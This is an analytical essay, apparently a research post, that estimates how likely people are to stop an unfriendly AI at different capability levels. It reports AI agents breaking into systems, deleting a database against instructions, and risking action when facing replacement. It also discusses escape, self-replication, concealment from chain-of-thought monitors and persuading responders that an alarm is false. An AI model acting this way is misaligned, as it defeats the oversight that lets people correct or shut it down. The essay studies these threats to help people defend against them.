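# Estimating how well humans could respond to an unfriendly AI, by capability level, and what the estimate does to overall risk

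## What response capacity is and where it enters a risk estimate

Response capacity is the probability that people can stop an AI system that has already begun to act against them, and can keep it stopped. Estimates of the risk from advanced AI often come as a single figure, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe. That figure depends on how likely an AI is to turn against people and how likely people are to stop it if it does. Response capacity is the second of these probabilities, and researchers have worked far more on the first. As Gruetzemacher points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), they write almost exclusively about prevention and alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend), and hardly at all about what to do once an AI operates outside human control.

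An *unfriendly AI* is any AI system that pursues goals its operators and the public do not want, and that someone would have to stop from pursuing them. The term applies whatever the cause, whether a flaw in training, sabotage or a carelessly worded task. The AI need not be malicious. OpenAI's agents were not when they broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The term excludes an AI that commits fraud on a criminal's instructions, because its operator wants the fraud. It also excludes what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", in which people depend on AI more and more over the years and lose the skill to do without it, though no system ever acts against them.

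The fear that machines will one day rule is older than the computer, and in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) it leads a people to destroy their machines. Alan Turing cited the novel in a 1951 paper, published after his death, when he predicted that machines would at some stage take control. In a radio talk the same year, he mentioned an obvious response, turning off the power at strategic moments. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people may act too slowly to correct a fast machine once it is running. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give complete world domination. Human response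 capacity against an AI with such a lead is roughly zero.

### The six stages of a response

A response has six stages: detection, attribution, decision, containment, eradication and recovery. Computer-security staff routinely go through much the same sequence on a small scale. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes among its typical incidents an attacker who takes over accounts with phishing emails and uses them for fraud. Suppose an accounts clerk at a firm types her password into a fake login page on Monday. The attacker starts reading her email at once, and on Thursday he writes to a customer in her name, giving new bank details for an unpaid invoice.

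*Detection* comes when the customer rings the firm's security staff to ask whether the new details are right. The detection time runs from the first unwanted act until someone able to respond knows of it, which here is three days. *Attribution* comes next. The staff see from the login records that the message was sent from the clerk's account but from a computer abroad, so the sender was an intruder and not a dishonest colleague. For an AI, attribution means establishing which system is acting and who runs it.

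Then somebody with authority has to decide whether to lock the account now or watch the intruder for a while to learn how far he got. Nelson and colleagues describe organisations that steer an attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can observe him, and warn that the delay can be dangerous because he may break into other systems meanwhile. They say that assessing an incident's risk and prioritising it correctly are perhaps the most critical decision points in the process.

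Locking the account is *containment*, which keeps the incident from spreading. But the intruder may also have set up a rule that forwards the clerk's mail to him, or stolen a second password. *Eradication* means finding and removing all of that. Nelson and colleagues caution that a team that searches only superficially may underestimate an incident and let it continue indefinitely on machines nobody is watching. In *recovery*, the firm changes passwords, restores files from clean backups and gets back to work. After an intrusion by a highly sophisticated attacker, it may also have to replace hardware.

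Gruetzemacher adapts an earlier edition of the same guidance to AI, and in his version moving from containment to eradication becomes the main difficulty. Containment means cutting an AI off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power it needs to operate. The AI may survive this, inactive or confined. If people restore the networks or the power before they have removed it, they face the same threat again, from an adversary that may have learned from its first attempt.

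If all six stages must succeed, and each has a 90% chance of success given that the earlier ones did, the whole response has a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of success. A response can therefore be much less likely to succeed than any single stage. But this estimate can be too low, because responders can sometimes retry a stage or skip one. For example, stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and a reactor shuts itself down when its readings leave the safe range, both before anyone has worked out the cause. Gruetzemacher wants similar circuit-breakers for AI accidents. He also notes that responders may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, which would do enormous damage but would not require them to know where the AI is.

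### R as a conditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. One example is the chance that a driver dies given a crash at 100 kilometres an hour, which is far higher than the same driver's chance of dying on an ordinary trip.

Response capacity, written R, likewise starts from the crash:

R = P(the response succeeds | an AI has become unfriendly, its capability level, the circumstances)

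The vertical bar means "given". Capability is part of the condition because a company that can easily switch off a system weaker than its own engineers may have no chance against one that outwits them. The circumstances include how many computers the AI can reach, whether anyone has rehearsed a response, and whether power stations have a manual cut-off that no intruder can override remotely. People can change R by changing some of these circumstances in advance.

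If U is the probability that an AI becomes unfriendly, the probability that one does and people fail to stop it is

risk = U × (1 − R)

Suppose U is 20%. The risk is then 18% if R is 10%, 10% if R is 50%, and 2% if R is 90%. Two people who agree about how AI systems are likely to behave can therefore reach risk estimates that differ ninefold. The risk is close to U for someone who thinks nobody could stop an unfriendly AI, because they put R near zero. Someone who is sure that people would shut it down in time puts R near one and has little reason to worry about U.

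The same increase in R cuts the risk by a larger proportion when R is already high. Raising R from 90% to 95% halves the risk, since failures fall from ten in a hundred to five. Raising it from 10% to 15% takes the risk in the example from 18% to 17%. A reader can't work out U or R from a merged figure alone. A risk of 10% may come from someone who expects unfriendly AI (U = 80%) and trusts the response (R = 87.5%), or from someone who thinks unfriendly AI unlikely (U = 12.5%) and the response weak (R = 20%). The first person has good reason to work on prevention, where there is much to gain, while the second has more room to improve the response.

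Some published estimates merge the two, as Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise argument about power-seeking AI does within one premise. A reader who wants to separate them has to watch for double counting. If an estimator has already lowered U because "we would just switch it off," multiplying by (1 − R) counts the off-switch twice.

The condition also means that R describes a world in which prevention has already failed. If an AI became unfriendly because its developer did too little monitoring, the same lack of monitoring will slow detection, and an R estimated from well-run companies will be too high. The opposite applies to an AI that turns unfriendly inside a closely watched test. U also depends on R. Gruetzemacher expects a credible response to deter an AI that weighs its chances, so a higher R would lower U. But he thinks deterrence may not work on an AI that knows its makers will soon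 replace it, since it may take significant risks anyway.

Finally, R applies to a single incident. If R is 99% for each of fifty independent incidents, the chance of success in all fifty is only about 61%.

### What counts as success

Two people who put R at 90% and 50% may agree on the facts, because one may count as a success an outcome that the other counts as a disaster. The usual starting point is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large international group of experts, defined this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, as Gruetzemacher quotes it, control is instead lost when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible".

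The new wording is more useful for estimating R because it distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely hard from cases where it is impossible. In the first, a response can still succeed, though with terrible losses; in the second, it has failed. The old wording left it unclear whether the first kind of case counted as loss of control, and the new wording includes it. Gruetzemacher adds that "impossible" need not mean extinction, since people might live on indefinitely in a dystopia or at the margins of a world they no longer run.

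Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort loss of control into three degrees in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, published by the research organisation Apollo Research. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. *Deviation* does some harm and is easy to contain, as when a coding agent wiped a company's database against explicit instructions. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The border between the first two is about $1.4 billion of damage, taken from a US government threshold for national-level cyberattacks and adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded, and the other four are Strict and end in human extinction.

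Stix and colleagues set out to measure severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), but they used the same dollar estimate for both. This is a problem for estimating R, which depends mainly on persistence. An AI that does $100 billion of damage in an hour and then stops gets the same persistence score as one that does it over ten years while people try and fail to remove it. The study also leaves out human disempowerment, so a world in which people survive under an AI they cannot remove has no obvious place on the scale.

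| Outcome | Degree (Stix and colleagues) | Regaining control | Does the response succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database and its operator stops it | Deviation | Easy | Yes |
| An AI locks administrators out of critical systems; people take the systems offline and recover slowly | Bounded | Extremely costly | Yes, at a high price |
| People hold an AI in check only by keeping networks down | Bounded | Extremely costly | Only while the networks stay down |
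| People live on under an AI they cannot remove | Outside the scheme | Impossible | No |
| Human extinction | Strict | Impossible | No |

The fourth row shows why survival is too low a bar. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Stix and colleagues quote, speaks of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which are different abilities. Correcting an AI means changing what it does while it keeps running, so that a hospital or power grid that relies on it can carry on. Shutting it down means stopping it and losing its services. Surviving it means only being alive afterwards, perhaps with the AI still in charge. If each counts as a minimum (at least surviving, at least shutting the AI down, and so on), the probabilities can only fall as the outcomes become more demanding. The same person might reasonably give 80% for surviving,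 60% for shutting down and 30% for correcting, and any of the three could be cited in a debate as "the chance that we cope".

The middle standard is the sensible one for R. A response succeeds if people regain the power to shut the AI down, leave no copy at large that could resume its activity, and keep that power afterwards. They have to do this before the point of no return, after which no available response can restore human control.

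But people may lack control even after a complete shutdown. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any AI gaining it. If an AI wrecks the communications and institutions a country uses to govern itself and then stops running, there is nothing left to switch off and nobody in charge. This is why the stages include recovery. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether people can still change course afterwards, and would consider it inadequate if it restored the infrastructure but concentrated power.

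The calculation should count the harm done by a successful response separately. Gruetzemacher's most drastic measures shut down power and production, and he expects them to harm billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. Such a response could defeat the AI, count towards R, and still be one of the worst events in history. Suppose again that U is 20% and R is 90%, and that one success in ten is a catastrophe of this kind. The chance of losing control for good is 2%, but the chance of either catastrophe is 20% × (10% + 9%), or 3.8%.

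## Describe the AI's capability relative to the people responding

R depends on the AI's capability level, so an estimate of R has to specify that level. "Human-level" is too vague. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that could replace people, Aguirre (2025) asks which humans the phrase refers to, and at which capabilities. An AI may write software better than most programmers and still be unable to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Two people who estimate R for "a human-level AI" may also be picturing different opponents. One may imagine the equivalent of a single clever hacker whom the security staff can lock out, while the other imagines ten thousand such hackers working around the clock.

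Capability also has no unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI on which one more point always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. A higher test score is usually good evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better. An estimator therefore can't say that R falls by so many points per unit of intelligence, but can instead describe a few levels in words, put them in order, and estimate R at each.

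### Ladders, profiles and thresholds

The simplest way to describe an AI's capability relative to people is as a series of levels. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) divides the development of AI into three ages. Narrow AI does particular tasks, sometimes better than any person, but cannot improve itself. Young AI is more capable than most humans but less capable than a superintelligence. It improves itself quickly because its owners may turn it off or a rival AI may overtake it. The levels within this age are stages of an escape, in which the AI turns against its makers, stays "jailed" on their machines for a time, and then hides on the internet until it is strong enough to take over. Mature AI has already taken over the Earth.

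A ladder is useful for estimating R because people would respond differently at each rung. If viruses with narrow AI appear gradually, Turchin and Denkenberger think antivirus companies may be able to prepare, or people could turn off the most vulnerable systems. They expect people to respond to a hidden AI by shutting down the internet, cutting off electricity worldwide or even launching nuclear strikes, but they add that an AI able to escape would probably have prepared for all this. Their rungs mix ability with location, however. An AI doesn't become cleverer by leaving its developer's data centre, though it becomes much harder to stop. A single ladder also hides that real systems are far ahead of people in some fields and far behind in others.

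A profile rates each ability separately. Aguirre's has three entries: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, looks instead for the "crucial capabilities" that would let an AI do enormous damage, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI could be dangerous with only these and be mediocre at everything else. The many dimensions of intelligence are therefore no reason to dismiss superintelligence, since an AI needs to be ahead only in the dimensions that matter. The drawback of a profile is that it can allow too many possible opponents for anyone to estimate R for them all. Seven abilities with four grades each give 4⁷, or 16,384, combinations.

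One can also describe the AI by what it could achieve, regardless of its specific abilities. The highest threshold is Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which is enough for complete world domination. Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) adds a lower one, the *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might do serious harm worldwide and kill at least ten million people.

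The lower threshold matters because an AI may not wait until it reaches the higher one. Sotala imagines two AI systems that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each does best to act when its own chance of success is greatest, even if that chance is slim. People might then face an AI that attacks early and fails, but only after killing millions. An estimator who considers only an AI that is sure to win will miss these cases, where R could be fairly high but the damage still terrible.

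Thresholds work badly as the condition in R, though, because they are defined by the result. We can know that R is near zero against an AI with a decisive strategic advantage without knowing which AIs would have one, since that depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

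Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence thinks as people do but far faster. A *collective* one consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation, and a *quality* one is much cleverer than people. Responders can slow a fast AI, or shrink a collective one, by taking away its computers. Removing computers may do little against an AI that has already thought of something they haven't. The three forms describe only AI far beyond people, and an AI could turn against its makers long before it reaches that level.

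### The abilities that bear on a response

Seven abilities matter most to the people who have to detect, contain and remove an AI:

- Cyber operations get the AI into machines that nobody gave it, and may let it alter the logs that responders read.
- Replication, meaning that the AI copies itself to new machines and runs there, makes eradication harder.
- Concealment lengthens the detection time and confuses attribution.
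- Persuasion works on the decision. An AI that convinces a manager that the alarm is false has no need to defeat the security team.
- Long-range planning allows the AI to prepare for the response before it does anything that would provoke one.
- Research could give it attacks that nobody has learned to defend against, or a better version of itself.
- Physical action decides whether the AI can keep going without people, who at present replace the failed chips and repair the power lines.

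The number of copies is the first of four circumstances that multiply these abilities. More copies help most with work that splits into independent pieces, such as searching a thousand networks for a weak one. They help less with a hard task that has to be done as a whole. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in its tracker *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and varied on the rest. No number of copies could therefore have completed much more than two thirds of the tasks. If each attempt had instead had an independent 50% chance of success, five copies would have had a 97% chance of at least one success on any given task.

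Speed also matters, and METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Access matters too, because, as Sotala points out, whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal needs only ordinary human intelligence to start a world war. An AI might get access without escaping, if its owners put it in charge of a company to make more money, or if it is officially only an adviser but nobody dares to ignore it. Money and computing power can make up for a missing ability. Turchin and Denkenberger describe ransomware that uses the ransoms to pay people to improve it and install it on other computers, and an AI without hands could hire people in the same way.

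### A scale with four levels

A four-level scale can combine these approaches for the purpose of estimating R. It is a working convenience and not an established classification.

| Level | The AI compared with people | What responders still have on their side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does worse than skilled professionals on long tasks | Better planning and judgement in almost every field |
| 2 | Matches skilled professionals in some fields, and runs as many copies at machine speed | The best human teams, and control of power and hardware |
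| 3 | Outperforms the best human teams in the fields that decide a conflict, but depends on infrastructure that people run | Control of power and hardware, if they can coordinate to use it |
| 4 | Outperforms all human institutions with their tools, and can sustain itself without people | Nothing that the AI needs |

To reach Level 4, an AI needs power stations, chip factories and machines to maintain them, as well as intelligence. An AI that needs people to keep its data centres running is at Level 3, however intelligent it is. If an AI's abilities are at different levels, its rating should be based on the abilities that its likely course of action requires. For example, an AI has to handle physical objects well to survive a worldwide power cut, but that ability hardly matters if it wants to steal money and hide.

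### Where the strongest systems stood in December 2026

The strongest systems with published results are at Level 2 overall on this scale. The ratings below are judgements, and several could reasonably be one level higher or lower.

| Ability | Level | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 2, perhaps 3 | Nobody defended the network in the hardest test |
| Persuasion | 1 or 2 | Experiments in conversation differ from misleading an incident team |
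| Long-range planning | 2 on work with checkable answers, 1 where judgement matters | Systems do worse on real work than on tests |
| Research | 2 as an assistant, 1 at deciding what is worth doing | The strongest models are unreleased |
| Concealment | 1 or 2 | The evidence is indirect |
| Replication | 1 or 2 | Breaking into a machine is only part of the task |
| Physical action | 1 | The measurement is of an older model |

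The best cyber evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive research. A model starts on one computer with no passwords for the network and has to gain control of the research systems. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, Zero Energy has no deliberate way in, and AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports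 that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

However, the network in the test had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff and no AI looking for intruders. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and Help Net Security adds that a mistake in the router's settings gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. The results are strong evidence that an AI can get into a network that nobody is watching, but they are much less informative about whether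 it could stay there while people hunted for it, so Level 3 remains open.

The usual measure of long-range planning is METR's *time horizon*. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate against these times, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A 40-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI can work alone. In November 2026, METR updated its measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task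 length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Such figures are rough. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or more. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on that set, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The professionals also start each task without knowing the system, as a new employee would, and someone who already knew it would be faster.

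A horizon doesn't measure how well an AI performs against opponents, which matters more for R. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. None of METR's tasks involved other agents, and very few punished mistakes. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the measure shows almost nothing of substance, because an AI that can't finish a week of undisturbed work is unlikely to manage a week of sabotage while people try to stop it. But an AI that can do the work may still fail at the sabotage, because it can retry code that fails but may not get another chance after setting off an alarm.

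Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam finds that the systems handle far shorter tasks in internal use than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI with poor judgement might choose a bad plan even if it can carry out each step well.

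AI already makes a large difference as a research assistant. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and found that the models' benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remain in control.

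An AI's persuasive ability is harder to rate relative to the people responding. AISI has published large-scale experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. But such experiments can't show whether an AI could talk a trained team out of shutting it down, since the team would have reason to distrust it and could refuse to talk.

Concealment depends partly on how much reasoning an AI can do without writing it down, because developers monitor what it writes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* suggests that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks this way that take humans roughly 15 to 40 minutes. That is enough to plan a lie, though probably not a long campaign. AIs are much weaker at physical tasks. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

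### Counting the responders' own AI

Responders have AI too, so an AI's capability level is always relative to the responders and the tools they have. If an AI can beat the best human security teams when they work unaided, but not when they use an equally good model, it is at Level 3 against the unaided teams and Level 2 against the equipped ones. Even if the AI doesn't change, its level can fall when defenders get better tools and rise when they lose them, for example because a company shuts down all copies of a model when one misbehaves.

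Turchin and Denkenberger think the most immediate danger to an escaped AI is a copy of itself. Its owners probably still have the original and could set a second copy to find and stop the first. This would give responders an AI as capable as the escaped one within hours. But the copy may share whatever flaw turned the first one against its makers, in which case responders would face two hostile AIs. Using a different model avoids some of this risk, if that model is capable enough.

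Whether the responders' AI is good enough depends on how far apart the leading systems are. In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that about 100 teams would reach general AI within two years of each other. If evenly spread, they would be about seven days apart, and no AI would be ahead for long. The gaps measured since then are longer. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models did 4 to 7 months earlier. If the length of task AI can handle (its horizon) doubles every 3.6 months, responders who depend on open models would have a horizon 2.2 to 3.8 times shorter. Against an AI that handles 40-hour tasks, theirs would handle tasks of roughly 10 to 19 hours. This conversion is rough because the lag comes from cyber tests and the doubling time from a broader set of tasks. It also doesn't estimate how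 the gap affects the odds of winning.

The gap could be wider if the unfriendly AI is a model that its developer hasn't released. METR investigated Anthropic and found that unreleased models, completed between July and October 2026, accounted for much of the company's acceleration. If one of these models turned against Anthropic, the company's staff might have a comparable model to respond with, but a hospital or an electricity company would not. The same AI could then be at Level 2 inside the company and at Level 3 everywhere else.

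An estimate of R should therefore describe both the AI and the people responding to it. "R against a Level 2 AI" is too vague. A better condition would be an AI with the cyber skills of GPT-6.2 Astra, running as a thousand copies inside its developer's network, against a security team that has the same model under its control and has practised using it.

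## Compare the time a response takes with the time the AI needs

Once an estimator has described the AI and the people responding to it, the simplest way to turn that description into a number is to compare how long the response takes with how long the AI needs to reach the point of no return.

Security engineers make the same comparison for guarded buildings. The program described in *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* estimates the probability that guards arrive before intruders finish their task. Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory show how to count backwards from the intruder's escape. An intruder who needs 30 seconds to reach the fence and 10 seconds to climb it will be gone in 40 seconds. If the guards need 100 seconds to respond, an alarm at that moment is a minute too late. The *critical detection point* is the last moment at which an alarm still gives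 the guards enough time. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) applies similar reasoning to computers, comparing the time an attacker needs to compromise a system with the time the defender needs to detect the attack and react.

### A race between two clocks

Nobody knows either time exactly, so the comparison has to use probabilities. The model below is illustrative and uses round numbers, not measurements, as inputs. It divides the response into three consecutive stages: detection, attribution, and a combined stage of decision and containment. The response succeeds if all three finish before the AI reaches the point of no return.

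Each stage has a constant rate, so its chance of finishing in the next hour is the same however long it has already lasted. A stage that takes 10 days on average has a rate of 1/10 per day. *Defense in Depth* (2019), a mathematical treatment of layered security, calls this a reasonable choice for detection when there is no reason to think that an attacker becomes easier or harder to detect over time.

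Suppose a stage has rate m and the AI reaches the point of no return at rate a. In any short interval of length h, the stage finishes with a probability of about mh, and the AI gets there with a probability of about ah. One of them eventually happens first, and the chance that it is the stage is

mh / (mh + ah) = m / (m + a)

If detection wins this race, attribution begins. Because the AI's rate is constant too, the days it has already spent bring it no closer to its goal, and attribution starts a fresh race against the same opponent. The chance of winning every race is therefore the product

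R = m₁/(m₁ + a) × m₂/(m₂ + a) × m₃/(m₃ + a)

The same formula is easier to use with average times. If the AI needs T days on average and a stage takes t days on average, the stage finishes before the AI does with probability T/(T + t).

Suppose detection takes 10 days on average, attribution 1 day, and decision and containment 3 days. Against an AI that needs 100 days, R is 100/110 × 100/101 × 100/103, or about 0.87. Against an AI that needs 10 days, R is 10/20 × 10/11 × 10/13, or about 0.35. In the second case, cutting detection to 1 day raises R to about 0.64.

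| Response | AI needs 100 days | AI needs 10 days | AI needs 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection 10 days, attribution 1, decision and containment 3 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| The same, with detection in 1 day | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Detection in 10 days, then immediate automatic containment | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Detection in 1 day, then immediate automatic containment | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Faster detection helps most in this example because detection is the slowest stage, but it can't make up for slow decisions. Against the 10-day AI, even instant detection would give an R of only 0.70. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical preprint from the company Bud Ecosystem, finds a similar limit when the delay after detection is fixed. In that paper, harm comes after 50 seconds on average and detection after 10. The chance of preventing the harm is 83% if the defence acts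 as soon as it detects the threat, and 46% if it takes another 30 seconds. With that 30-second delay, instant detection would raise the chance to only 55%.

Automatic containment removes the delay, but it will sometimes act on a false alarm. For this reason, Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure, and wants such a shutdown to require the highest political authorisation. The most drastic measures are therefore likely to be the slowest.

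An estimator who can't name an average time can start from the probability that the AI succeeds by a certain date. *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (2015) converts a probability p of success within time t into a rate of −ln(1 − p)/t. The average time is 1 divided by that rate, so a 30% chance that the AI reaches the point of no return within 30 days implies an average of about 84 days.

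These figures are only the chance of containing the AI in time. R also requires people to remove the AI before they lift the containment, because otherwise they would have to contain it in time again.

### Copies that multiply

In the race above, containment takes three days on average however long the AI has been active. That may be realistic for an AI confined to its developer's machines, but an AI that copies itself adds to the work every day. Suppose it starts with 100 copies, the number doubles every two days, and responders can remove 1,000 copies a day once they are ready. The copies grow at a rate of about 35% a day, so responders can keep up only while there are fewer than about 2,900. The AI passes that number in just under ten days.

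If the responders are ready after 5 days, the average total with quick detection, they face about 570 copies and clear them within a day. If they are ready after 14 days, the average with slow detection, they face 12,800 copies and fall further behind every day. Unless they can increase their capacity, responders who start after day ten can't catch up, even if nothing dramatic happened that day.

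In general, a response has to remove copies of the AI faster than they multiply. A team that cleans machines by hand can remove roughly a fixed number a day, so if it starts late, the copies may already be multiplying faster than it can remove them. An automatic update that reaches every machine removes something closer to a fixed share, so it can still succeed after a late start if it removes more than half of the copies in each doubling time.

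*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) notes that researchers have long modelled malware as an epidemic with a reproduction number. For an AI, this is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. The population dies out if the number is below one, and even if it is above one, the population may die out by chance while it is small. If rates are constant and the number is 1.5, a population that starts with one copy dies out two times in three, but one that starts with ten dies out less than 2% of the time. Gruetzemacher identifies a similar opportunity in what he calls the "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable AI has begun to operate independently but hasn't yet built redundant infrastructure.

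How much time people have to respond depends heavily on the doubling time. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, describes how the Code-Red worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers in a very short period in 2001. Slides from CAIDA, an internet research centre, give 24 hours as a reasonable estimate of the time needed for a wide-scale human response to an outbreak. In that time, a population that doubles every two days grows by 41%. One that doubles every hour would grow almost 17-million-fold if it didn't run out of machines first, and only automatic defences could stop it.

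Cooperation between copies may create a threshold too. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model AI agents that acquire computers in order to run more agents. Suppose each agent works alone and succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ new agents on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members in the time one attempt takes. The population then grows only if

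q > μ/κ

The size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows, because additions and losses both rise in proportion to it. If each success adds one agent and a fifth of the agents disappear in the time an attempt takes, more than one attempt in five has to succeed for the population to grow.

If the agents pool their work, however, a larger group succeeds more often. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group needs a 20% success rate to grow, and 16 agents achieve only 10%, so a laboratory testing 16 agents would see the group shrink. Each doubling of the group reduces its failure rate by just 2.4%. But a group of more than about 463 agents would grow without any agent becoming more capable. The threshold is very sensitive to the benefit of cooperation. Doubling that benefit in the formula would lower the threshold to about 86.

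No measurements yet show where such a threshold lies for real systems, or whether they have one. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents together on a mathematics problem, while its published results for groups of agents on cyber tasks stop at 16. Their model assumes the same loss rate at every population size, although a large population may be easier to notice, and it sets no limit on available computers. If a threshold exists, it could also help responders, who could push the population below it and expect the rest to dwindle.

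*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that reliable self-replication could bring a "point of no return", because shutting down servers would no longer work. That conclusion also requires the AI to make copies at least as fast as people remove them, because otherwise the number of copies will fall.

### Where the assumptions fail

The stages of a real response can overlap, as Sienicki and Sienicki note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), and responders can sometimes skip one. If the responders in the example contain the 10-day AI without first attributing the attack, R rises from 0.35 to 0.38. The gain is small because attribution takes only a day in the example. It would be larger if attribution took weeks.

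Assuming a constant rate is a more serious problem, especially for the AI. It implies that an AI needing 100 days on average has a 9.5% chance of finishing in the first ten. This is implausible if the AI has to complete a long series of steps, because their total time varies much less. If the AI needs exactly 100 days, R is above 0.99 instead of 0.87. If it needs exactly 10 days, R rises from 0.35 to 0.44 with slow detection and from 0.64 to 0.92 with fast detection. The simple model may therefore be too pessimistic when the AI has many steps to complete.

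CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024) offers some support for optimism about detection. In the model's initial runs, a successful intruder had to be several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender was at detecting intruders. But the model is abstract, and an AI that can alter the logs might have an advantage that large. Detection may also be least likely early on, when it would be most useful. If an AI does nothing conspicuous until two days before it finishes, responders who need four days will already have missed their critical detection point.

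The AI's average time is very uncertain. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) says people could lose control in an instant or over years. An estimator should calculate R for each plausible time and then average the results, because averaging the times first overestimates R. If 10 and 100 days are equally likely, the average R is 0.61, but using the average time of 55 days gives 0.79. R is lower still if faster AIs also tend to be harder to detect. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* similarly notes that its simple formula holds only if the time to harm is independent of the times for detection and mitigation.

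A Level 1 AI may never be able to reach the point of no return, even if nobody stops it, but a constant rate also implies that it eventually will. If only one in five such AIs could ever reach that point, and those that could would need 10 days, R is 1 − 0.2 × 0.65, or 0.87, whereas the race alone gives 0.35.

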